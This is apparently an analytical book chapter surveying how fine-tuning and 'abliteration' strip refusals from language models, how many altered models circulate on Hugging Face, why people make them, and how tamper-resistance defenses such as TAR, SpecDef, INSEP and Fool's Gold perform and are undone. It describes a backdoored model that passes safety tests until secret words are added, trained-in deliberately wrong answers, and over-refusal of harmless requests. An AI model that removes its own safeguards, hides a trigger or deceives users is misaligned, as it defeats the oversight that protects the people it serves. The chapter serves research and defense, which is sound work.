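Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how such training changed both models. They collected 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, such as malware and fraud, so the test showed how far the models' answers complied with the accompanying terms. GPT-4 rated each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating before and after fine-tuning.

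| Added training | Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none of them harmful | 0% → 72.1% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

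(The obedience row shows the highest result from several lengths of training.)

The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make these models safe. Further training on just ten examples undid much of that work, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it cost less than 20 cents. None of the test requests appeared in this added training, so the models had learned to answer harmful requests in general rather than just memorizing a few forbidden answers.

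OpenAI kept GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights on its own servers and screened the data that customers uploaded, but the screening stopped none of these experiments. The obedience examples contained nothing objectionable, and GPT-4 didn't flag them either when the researchers asked it to check. Keeping the weights private is therefore not enough to protect refusals if customers can fine-tune the model.

Both models are now obsolete, and the researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so a customer might not have been able to repeat the experiment for long. The top rating means only that the model fully complied, and a criminal might have found the answer useless. But the result was not limited to those two old models. *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the University of Waterloo has since tested 21 popular open-weight models and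 found that all of them could be altered to bypass their protections.

### Losing refusals by accident

The last two rows of the table cover users with no bad intentions. Alpaca and Dolly are datasets of ordinary tasks and helpful answers that developers widely used to make models more useful. After one pass of training on either dataset, both models gave the most harmful kind of answer far more often than before. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that turns a model into a tutor for high-school students and trusts the original safety training without checking whether it still works.

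Latour's terms don't describe this case well. A driver who has the seat-belt sensor disconnected is pursuing an antiprogram, and most of the devices discussed so far likewise lose their script only if someone wants it gone. The maker of the tutor has no antiprogram and may fully agree with the norm that the fine-tuning weakens, like a garage that fits new seat covers and accidentally disables the sensor.

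Refusals weakened most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suspected that the original safety training had covered some subjects less thoroughly than others, but they couldn't rule out a cause in pretraining.

Later work found the same effect in newer models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated the Dolly experiment on one Llama 3.1 model and two Qwen 2.5 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The models scored between 0.2 and 0.3 afterwards on a scale where 0 is harmless, substantially higher than before. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with more harmful requests after training on school math problems, sentences labeled by sentiment, or computer code.

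Researchers have not settled why harmless text has this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews the proposed explanations, including the shallowness and elasticity described in the previous section, and adds that the effect also depends on how closely the new examples resemble those the developer used for safety training. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found links between the effect and more ordinary properties of a dataset, such as the length of its prompts and the variety of its vocabulary. A company preparing training data for an insurance chatbot is unlikely to check either property.

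The content of the training data does matter, however. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and it shifted them far more than correct advice did. A clinic that chooses its data carefully therefore runs a smaller risk than one that trains on whatever it can find, but according to the earlier results it still runs some risk.

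People who cause this damage may have no reason to suspect it. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, calls the loss "silent" because image quality often held steady or improved after harmless fine-tuning, while harmful output returned. A developer who tests only what the fine-tuning was meant to improve will see an improvement. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing such damage, is meant for these developers, who know what went into the model and can test it before anyone else uses it.

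Repairs help but may not fully restore refusal. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 examples of safe behavior into that data, the share rose only to 19.7 percent, and doubling the number of safe examples brought no further improvement.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 labeled derivatives of four small open-weight models. Their makers had adapted them for purposes that included writing code and screening other models' output, and some had deliberately removed refusals. A business that wants to reuse one of these derivatives often has an incomplete account of how its maker trained it. It can't tell from the label whether the refusals are intact, were lost by accident or were removed on purpose.

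### Counting the deliberate removals

People who deliberately remove refusals usually label their models "uncensored" or "abliterated", because these labels attract users. "Abliterated" is a term for one popular method, which suppresses the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. Researchers and journalists count these labels on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

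*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, gives the most detailed count. By September 2025 the site held 8,608 collections of model files whose names, tags or descriptions suggested weakened safeguards, and people had downloaded them 43.1 million times. They made up less than half a percent of the site's more than 2 million models. By comparison, one ordinary model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, had 38.4 million downloads.

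These figures are rough. The search terms included "roleplay", which covers models made for interactive fiction. Many of the files are the same model repackaged for different computers. One person who runs a model on several machines may download it several times. The site also hides or doesn't track downloads for about a tenth of the collections.

Later counts are lower than Sokhansanj's only because they searched for narrower labels, so they don't show that removal has become less common. In May 2026, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, found over 6,000 models labeled as abliterated, compared with about 600 in 2024. In July, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted more than 6,500 with that label or one of two similar ones. The NPR comparison uses one label throughout and suggests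 rapid growth, though some of that growth may come from a newer method replacing older ones.

A label doesn't prove that the removal worked. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones, and another model judged the answers. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0 percent of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. Model size made no consistent difference. Some of the altered models were made from originals that weren't tested, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of removal. "Unsafe" was also a broad category that included both requests for help with fraud and requests that touched on China's rules about social stability. A reader in Paris or Taipei might consider some of the answers counted as failures to be ordinary political speech.

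Removing refusals has also become easier. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 with 2024 technology. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that the job once took a senior data scientist and that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. His company sells protection against such models, but the increase in their number is consistent with his account. The largest models still cost more to modify, though the price is small for a business or a criminal group. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts it at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

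### The electrician and the publisher

Most people who use an altered model didn't alter it. The 20 busiest accounts in Sokhansanj's data supplied 85.8 percent of the downloads, and one of them supplied 21.5 percent. Most of the accounts seem to belong to individuals or small teams rather than institutions.

The people behind these accounts resemble the electrician in French Polynesia who bypassed the battery regulator for his customers. He had to visit every house, but a publisher of altered models does the work once and everyone else can copy the result, as with a film whose copy protection has been removed.

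Copying also changes the relationship between the expert and the people who benefit. The electrician knew the households, came back the next morning, and would have heard if his fuse had damaged the battery. A model's publisher may be known only by a username and doesn't know who the users are or what they want, and the users have little way to check the work. Some of the busiest accounts mainly convert and repackage models, including ones that others have altered, so the person who supplies a file may not know exactly what was done to it either.

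Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that passed an ordinary safety test, with only 4.2 percent of its answers getting the worst rating. When they added a few secret words to the end of the same requests, 63.3 percent of its answers got that rating. Someone who downloaded such a model and ran an ordinary safety test would wrongly conclude that its refusals were reliable.

Files can also contain accidental faults. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found that one altered model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the user's instructions before they reached the model. Fafuła therefore had to discard the first set of results.

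Some people don't need to download an altered model, because someone else can run it and sell them access. Ordinary resellers seem mostly not to do this. In October 2025 Sokhansanj looked at one large service that offered 529 models and found only one altered model. Criminals have been more willing to sell access, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examines malicious services built on altered models. A seller of access is closer to the electrician than a publisher is, because the seller has paying customers and a reason to keep the model working. The seller can also see what customers ask for, which nobody can do when a copy runs on a private computer.

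### What else the removal changes

Publishers often present removal as taking out the refusals and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This is nearly right for ability. Sokhansanj's altered models gave errors in 0.6 percent of answers and nonsense in 2.6 percent, while the unaltered models produced neither. Arditi and colleagues also reported small effects on ability.

Fafuła looked for changes in judgment instead, testing one model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each was tested in its original form and in an altered version, with both altered versions made by the same publisher. All four played the research director of an investment fund. They received identical briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted each week, for 18 weeks, whether each share would rise or fall, making 21,600 predictions in all. None of them refused, so any difference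 between the original and altered versions had to be a side effect of the alteration.

The altered models were more optimistic. The altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words of doubt when the task required them to criticize their own prediction, with Qwen's falling from 3.46 to 1.29 per hundred words. Stated confidence rose in Qwen and fell very slightly in Gemma. The altered models were no better or worse at predicting shares than the originals, and the accuracy of all four was close to chance.

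The optimism result is the strongest, because Fafuła predicted it in writing before collecting the data. The finding about doubt is weaker, because the list of words to count was fixed only after the data had been collected. The results come from two models and one publisher, so they can't establish what removal does in general. A fund manager's optimism isn't dangerous in itself, but the same shift could matter more in a model that advises a patient or operates other software, and its user would have no reason to expect it.

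Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that he worried most about the cheerfulness of some altered models, which praised the idea of building a bomb. Fafuła's result gives some support to this impression, but nobody has tested whether this enthusiasm and the optimism about shares have a common cause.

### Why people do it

Eric Hartford, who published some of the early altered models, explained his reasons in a blog post in May 2023. His main reason was ownership. He wrote that his toaster, car and knife do what he wants, and he saw no reason why a model on his own computer should decide whether to answer him. He also objected that popular models reflected the outlook of their American makers, although people with other views and in other countries use them too. Finally, he argued that refusals got in the way of legitimate work, such as writing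 a novel, which may need a character who does terrible things.

In his last argument, Hartford proposed starting with a model that had no norms, so that each group could add its own. So he didn't oppose building norms into models. In Akrich's terms, he wanted to remove one script to make room for others, and he thought the choice belonged to the user.

The argument from ownership is strong when only the owner bears the consequences, as is mostly true of not wearing a seat belt, but weaker when other people do. Hartford's own example of the car shows this, because the law doesn't let its owner remove the emission controls. Someone who asks a model for frank medical information bears the consequences themselves, while someone who asks for malware puts others at risk, and removing refusal removes it for both.

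Refusals of harmless requests strengthen Hartford's case. Pattison and Manuali found that models often declined to help people get around even indefensible rules. Michigan Public reports that users complained to companies about refusals of innocuous requests, which asked for less than help getting around a rule. People who study crime have a different reason to remove refusals. Schwartz warns about altered models but says they help to catch offenders and do security research, and Hunter says police may use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Similarly, someone who trains bank staff to recognize fraudulent emails has little use for a model that declines to write a convincing one.

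The developer of one popular removal tool gave NPR a political reason. He objects to a very small group of companies deciding what is acceptable, and he expects the powerful to have unrestricted models regardless. If nobody else has them, he argues, the present distribution of power will become permanent. This argument is largely a prediction, and it assumes that an altered public model would be as capable as the models that governments and large companies keep to themselves. His objection to who chooses the norms doesn't depend on that prediction.

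The clearest example in favor of removal involves norms that a state chose. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025. The model declined to answer questions on subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, or repeated the official line. In February the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version. Perplexity worked with experts to identify about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, then trained the model on factual answers to questions about them. It reported that the model now answered such questions and that its reasoning was about as good as before.

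As in the other cases, a skilled party took a released model, trained away some of its refusals and gave the result to everyone. Many people who deplore altered models would approve of this one because they think DeepSeek's norm was bad. Their objection to the others therefore can't be that tampering with a maker's norms is wrong in itself. This fits Akrich and Latour's rule that what counts as a program or an antiprogram depends on the analyst's starting point.

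Perplexity also replaced the refusals with answers, so it had to decide what a factual answer about Taiwan would be. Hartford would presumably want users to be able to change that answer too. The problem isn't confined to Chinese models. *New Free Speech Concern*, Slashdot's summary of a 2026 Associated Press report, describes a study in which chatbots reflected restrictive governments' limits on speech even for users in free countries. The board that published the study couldn't determine the cause, but suggested biased training data and companies' caution about legal risk as possible causes.

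### The harm on record

The best-documented harm involves images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports almost 35,000 downloadable image models, each fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. They had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Ninety-six percent depicted women, and many were intended for making sexual images without the subject's consent.

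These figures come from the same kind of source as the counts of altered language models, but they are better evidence of harm. A novelist or a swindler might use an uncensored language model, but a sexual image model of one named woman has no comparable range of uses, and publishing it already injures her. The makers of these variants also added a likeness that the original model couldn't reliably produce, which is different from removing a refusal. Even a refusal that no one could remove would therefore have dealt with only part of the problem.

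With language models, the evidence of harm is mostly single reports. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack with explosives. On a forum for cybercriminals, one user recommended a removal tool to another who wanted to make scam calls. Counterterrorism specialists take such cases seriously, and CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) treats altered open-weight models as a separate problem. No one has counted the crimes, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because the models run on private computers and send no records to their makers.

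The models' abilities are better established. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of Zhipu's model. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of such abilities, managed 56. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with Zhipu and doesn't publish its own models' weights, but the American government's testing center also examined GLM-5.3 and rated its abilities highly.

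A week later, the analyst Nathan Lambert replied that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He took this as a reason not to ban open models. The absence of attributed attacks counts against the most alarming forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that no harm occurred, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and be found out. Fasano and colleagues themselves point out that the same abilities help people who defend computer systems.

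These abilities also complicate the case against removal. If simple techniques defeat the original model's safeguards most of the time, an attacker gains only convenience from an altered copy. Removal makes the most difference where the original reliably refuses. In Sokhansanj's tests, compliance with requests for harmful instructions, including help with fraud, rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent after removal.

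Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is some way from offering the result to everyone. The distinction also weakens part of the case for public copies, because a security laboratory or police force that needs an altered model can make its own cheaply and keep it private. Novelists and people tired of needless refusals mostly can't or won't do this, so they and less skilled criminals depend on people who publish altered models, as the Polynesian households depended on their electrician.

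## Can safety training be made hard to undo?

A developer can't stop people who hold a model's weights from training them further, but it controls what the weights are like at release. Researchers have tried to make safeguards hard to remove before that point. Some train the model against simulated attacks or build it so that it breaks when retrained. Others obscure the internal signal that removal methods rely on, move safety lessons into pretraining, or teach the model to give wrong answers once its refusals are gone. Most of these methods are meant to raise *C* in the earlier arithmetic about films and trucks, which is the cost of the one removal that everyone else can copy.

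### Rehearsing the attack

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer repeatedly attacks its own model during training and adjusts the weights so the attacks stop working. The method assumes an attacker who has all the weights and can fine-tune them for around 500 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. It doesn't cover an attacker willing to spend a large part of what pretraining cost, since that person could train an unrestricted model from scratch.

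The developer begins with an ordinary safeguard, which can be weak, such as refusal training or a technique that suppresses the model's knowledge of a subject like biological weapons. Training then runs in two nested loops. The inner loop copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop checks how much of the safeguard survived in the copy, then adjusts the original so that a copy attacked in the same way would be slightly safer. It also checks that the original still handles ordinary text. The program then discards the copy and repeats the process on the adjusted original with another simulated attack. In the experiments on dangerous knowledge, the outer loop ran 750 times.

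The outer loop looks for weights *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

*λ*₁ · E[*L*₁(attack(*θ*))] + *λ*₂ · *L*₂(*θ*).

In the first term, attack(*θ*) stands for the weights of the copy after a simulated attack. *L*₁ is a penalty that grows as the copy's safeguard weakens, and E averages over the different attacks. The second term concerns the original, before any attack. Its penalty grows as the model gets worse at harmless text:

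*L*₂(*θ*) = E[−log *p*(*x*) + ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²].

Here *x* is a piece of harmless text, and −log *p*(*x*) measures how badly the model predicts it, as in pretraining. The other part compares the model's activations *h*(*x*) with *h*₀(*x*), its activations before this training began, which discourages changes in how the model processes harmless subjects. The numbers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the two aims (4 and 1 for biology). Without the second term, a developer could get perfect resistance by filling the model with random numbers.

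TAR simplifies the calculation by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to the model's weights. It works out which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies that change to the original. An exact calculation would have to trace how a small change to the original alters all 64 steps of the attack.

Much depends on the choice of *L*₁. In 2023 Peter Henderson and others, working with an older kind of language model, had tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error shot up in the first few steps of the attack and then fell back, so an attacker who simply kept going would have succeeded. For dangerous knowledge they used entropy instead, which measures how undecided the model is about the next token:

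*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

If four tokens are equally likely, *H* is 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, *H* is 0.17. Rewarding high entropy in the attacked copy makes it guess about dangerous subjects, and with enough training it kept guessing through all 64 steps. For refusals, *L*₁ comes from DPO, the preference method described earlier, and grows when the attacked copy favors a harmful answer over a refusal.

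### What TAR achieved

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B and tested it with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons without being dangerous themselves, and random guessing gets 25 percent right. For biosecurity they ran 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Llama 3 8B | Biosecurity questions right before attack | Average after attack | General questions right before attack |
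|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU, an earlier method | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

The earlier method suppressed the knowledge as well as TAR did until someone attacked the model, and then most of the knowledge came back. TAR kept the average score close to guessing even under attack, but it also greatly reduced the model's ordinary ability, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects.

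The average overstates how well the defense works, because an attacker needs only one method that succeeds. Six of the 26 attacks brought biosecurity accuracy back to 52 percent or more, and the best reached 68 percent, almost as high as with no defense. TAR held up better in chemistry and cybersecurity, where no attack got above 38 percent. Tamirisa and colleagues found TAR less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights, and against some settings that the simulated attacks hadn't included. They thought later work could easily fix these weaknesses.

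TAR was much less effective at keeping a model refusing harmful requests. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9 percent of them, against 72.5 percent for ordinary Llama 3, and its conversation score dropped from 8.1 to 6.3. TAR's reputation therefore rests mostly on its results for hiding knowledge.

The durability claim also became weaker. In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote that attackers couldn't remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps, and reported tests of up to 5,000. In the abstract of the published version, they claim hundreds of steps. Work on the approach continues, for example in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

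### When other researchers attacked

Developers usually test a defense against attacks they have thought of. In December 2024 Xiangyu Qi, whose earlier work had shown how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* with Boyi Wei and others. According to Russinovich's summary in *Fool's Gold* (2026), the paper's lesson is that durability tests mislead unless the tester adapts the attack to the defended model and states what the attacker can do. An attack may fail against a defended model only because it had the wrong settings.

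Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) designed *TamperBench*, a Waterloo-led test of 21 open-weight models, with this problem in mind. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, including harmless fine-tuning, training on harmful examples and interference with activations, and searched 40 combinations of settings for each kind. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general ability, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is little use to a criminal. An automated grader scored the answers from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful. For every model, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74.

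Five of the 21 models were copies of Llama 3 8B with published defenses. TAR did best in the worst case, scoring 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88 (lower is better). But even before any attack, the TAR copy answered only about 18 percent of the general questions correctly, against roughly 45 percent for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and part came from answers in the wrong format.

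Hossain and colleagues also built seven defenses themselves and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defenses cut Llama's general score below 10 percent but still left it highly harmful after an attack.

The defenses did better when the attack was weak. With at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful examples, a well-tuned defense called Booster reduced one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version tested scored 0.82 or more. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but there was no sign that size helps in a smaller trial with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion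 version.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, followed models through an attack instead of looking only at the end. A model that holds for 400 steps is harder to attack than one that fails after 50, even if both finish in the same state. Every 100 steps they multiplied two numbers,

score = safety × capability,

and averaged the result over 500 steps. Safety is the share of biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability is the share of general questions it gets right. Multiplying them penalizes a model that becomes safe by becoming useless. A model at 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.30, and one at 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.09.

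The TAR version of Llama 3 came last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145. Undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, and the best defended model scored only 0.321. Microsoft's small Phi-3, which had no special defense, had the top score, 0.358. TAR's average safety was 0.917, well above the 0.75 that a model would score by guessing at random and getting a quarter of the questions right. A model that answers much less accurately than chance has probably stopped giving usable answers, which agrees with the formatting trouble in TamperBench. The test used only 100 questions per benchmark, so small differences in the ranking mean little, but the gap between TAR and undefended Llama 3.1 is large.

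TAR slows an attacker down. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the fine-tuning steps a model needed to get 60 percent of the biosecurity questions right. At four of five learning rates (the size of each adjustment), the TAR model needed 66 to 126 steps, while undefended Llama 3.1 needed 10 to 30. At the slowest rate, the TAR model's score had barely moved after 510 steps. However, the attacker chooses the rate, so can avoid the slowest one, and the undefended model started closer to the target. Overall, TAR made recovery roughly a few times slower.

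Some defenses built against fine-tuning also fail against other kinds of change to the weights.

### Models that break when someone retrains them

Another approach is to let people retrain the model but try to make the result worthless. A car built this way would let a mechanic disconnect the seat-belt sensor but then wouldn't run. TamperBench included one such method, Self-Degraded Defense. On two of the three models, its average score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TamperBench ignored attacks that ruined a model's general ability, which ought to favor this defense, but attackers still found settings that removed the refusals and kept the ability.

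Rosati and colleagues built a more drastic version, SpecDef, on a basic fact about training. The algorithm moves each weight downhill by a step proportional to the slope. If the slope changes very quickly, the same step overshoots. Suppose the error is ½*Lx*², where *x* is the distance from the best setting and *L* measures the curvature. A step at learning rate *η* changes the distance to

*x* · (1 − *ηL*).

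With a learning rate of *η* = 0.01 and a curvature of *L* = 100, one step reaches the minimum. With *L* = 1,000,000, the same step multiplies the distance to the minimum by −9,999, which ruins the model. An attacker could cut the learning rate to 0.000001, but then each step in a direction with ordinary curvature, *L* = 1, would close only a millionth of the remaining distance.

SpecDef creates such curvature without changing what the model does. It multiplies some quantities inside a layer by a large number and adds another layer that divides by the same number. The two cancel when the model runs, but not during training, because a tiny change in one layer passes through the huge multiplier in the other. With a multiplier of 10,000, attempts to restore biological knowledge to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrecked the model at all five learning rates. Stopping harmful fine-tuning completely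 required a multiplier of a million. Before fine-tuning, the defense barely changed scores on ordinary tests. Applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

Rosati and colleagues then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this. If the largest multiplier is *M*, someone who makes the model about *k* times deeper can reduce it to

*M*^(1/*k*).

A multiplier of a million falls to 100 when *k* is 3, and to 10 when *k* is 6. The defender can raise *M* as far as the computer's arithmetic allows, but the attacker's work grows only in proportion to *k*. They argue that, under standard assumptions, the theorem covers every defense that works by making harmful training converge more slowly. It doesn't rule out other kinds of defense, and they call for research into those.

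Nobody has proved a useful guarantee that safety training can't be undone. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes research on mathematically verifiable limits to what a model can do as promising but not yet demonstrated on frontier models.

### Blurring the signal

The popular removal method that suppresses the refusal direction has to find that direction first, by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. INSEP, the defense by Brugere and colleagues, makes the two sets hard to tell apart along that line. It measures their separation as

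*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless requests along the direction and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are their variances. If the averages are 3 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, *d* is 4. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 1.9, *d* falls to 0.04 and the comparison reveals very little. At each step an adversary within the training picks the requests that are still easiest to separate, and the defense works on those. Other terms in the objective keep the model refusing what it refused before and answering what it answered before, so refusal has to depend on something other than this direction.

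Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the standard form of the removal method produced a harm score of 0.80 without a defense and 0.05 with INSEP. A stronger automated version raised those scores to 0.85 and 0.17. General knowledge was unaffected. They also showed that defenses can't be ranked by harm scores alone. One of the other defenses lowered a small Llama model's harm score to 0.003, but the model then refused 86 percent of harmless requests.

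These are the best results for any defense discussed here, but against a narrower threat. INSEP's developers didn't test it against harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate problem, or against an attacker who searches for a new direction in the defended model. They say it makes removal harder, not impossible.

### Safety lessons in pretraining

Ordinary refusal training comes late and uses little data. In Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity, this is one reason it is weak. If they are right, safety training should last longer when it is part of pretraining. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Safety Pretraining*.

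The researchers scored web text for harmfulness and had another model rewrite the harmful parts. For instance, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the most harmful material into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and into essays about why such requests are wrong. They also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages so that the model being trained would learn to distinguish them from other text.

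After the usual safety fine-tuning, this model and a conventionally pretrained one both complied with almost no harmful requests. Fine-tuning both on school mathematics then raised compliance to 38.8 percent in the conventional model and 8.4 percent in the safety-pretrained one. The timing of the tags mattered, since adding them only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30 percent.

A model trained only on the safest text did worse than the conventional one, at 43.8 percent. Adding the rewritten material lowered the figure to 33.6 percent, the refusal dialogues to 25.1 percent and the moral essays to 20.0 percent. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model needs to be trained on text about harmful subjects to learn how to respond to them.

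The main experiments tested whether harmless fine-tuning would accidentally damage one small model's safety training, not whether someone could deliberately remove it. The method also has to start with pretraining, so it can't protect an existing model, and few organizations can afford to repeat pretraining for a leading model.

### Wrong answers on purpose

*Fool's Gold* assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusal. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, trains the model so that if refusal is removed, its answers to dangerous requests contain errors. Training simulates the removal and rewards the altered model for fluent, confident answers in which one critical detail is false. Separate penalties keep the unaltered model refusing dangerous requests and answering ordinary ones as before.

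An experiment with a harmless marker word showed that training can tie behavior to the alteration in this way. A model that learned to produce the word under simulated removal did so in 0.55 percent of cases before a real removal and 99.98 percent afterwards. In a model that learned the word in the ordinary way, the rate fell from 78 percent to 0.14 percent.

Russinovich then tried the defense on eight models, using dangerous requests about chemistry and biology, and seven met the targets set in advance. Once their refusals were gone, between 51 and 90 percent of these models' answers contained an error that would make the procedure fail, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. Another language model judged the answers. A human expert who checked a sample was stricter about the answers it had judged free of such errors, including those from undefended models. Correcting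 for this roughly halves the estimated benefit.

The protection varies widely between models. By combining 64 answers to the same question, an attacker could assemble a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of questions with one model and 62.5 percent with another. Further training on answers from an independent model also undid much of the effect. An attacker can also use the original model if the developer ever published it without the defense. The attacker may not need to alter the weights at all. When Russinovich applied known prompting tricks to an unaltered defended model, the model refused only 1.7 percent of the requests, and its answers were wrong no more often than the original's.

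An altered model that gives deceptive answers may mislead people who had no part in altering it, such as a novelist, or someone tired of needless refusals, who downloaded the copy. It is as if a mechanic disconnected a car's seat-belt sensor, which also made the brake warning light unreliable, and then sold the car. Deceiving someone who wants to build a weapon, by contrast, seems easy to defend, because such a person has no claim to accurate instructions, and police and computer security teams have long used decoys.

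A wrong answer can also be more dangerous than a right one, because a failed procedure may explode or release a gas. In Russinovich's audit, 6.9 percent of the defended models' answers might have increased the danger, compared with 1.3 percent of undefended models' ordinary mistakes. The defended version of gpt-oss-20b was also about 5 percentage points more likely to give specific wrong answers to harmless laboratory questions, even with its refusals intact.

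Russinovich proposes publishing a warning with any model defended this way, and had not released such a model when the paper appeared. A warning wouldn't ruin the defense, because an attacker who knows that many answers are false still doesn't know which ones. But the warning protects other people only if everyone who republishes an altered copy includes it.

Anyone who trains models can use the technique, including a government that wants to protect its censorship. It could train a model to decline questions about a massacre and to give a false account if somebody removed the refusal. People who approve of Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek's model would find the false account much harder to accept than a plain refusal, which at least shows the reader that something is missing.

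### Keeping out the wrong people

Open-weight models are useful largely because people can adapt them. SpecDef stops fine-tuning on any subject, since its curvature doesn't depend on whether the new examples concern nerve agents or radiology. A hospital that downloaded a model with this defense couldn't fine-tune it. Similarly, the non-standard plugs in the lighting kit Akrich studied kept out electricians who might have repaired it. The hospital has an easier solution than the kit's users had, because it can choose another model. If strong protection drives customers to unprotected models, it prevents very little misuse.

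TAR is more selective in principle, because its simulated attacks involve particular subjects and the second term of its training objective is meant to preserve everything else. In practice, a TAR model is less capable in general, even before its users train it further. The designers Akrich describes could at least say what each restriction was for, but someone who finds that a TAR model answers ordinary questions badly can't tell which failures the protection caused.

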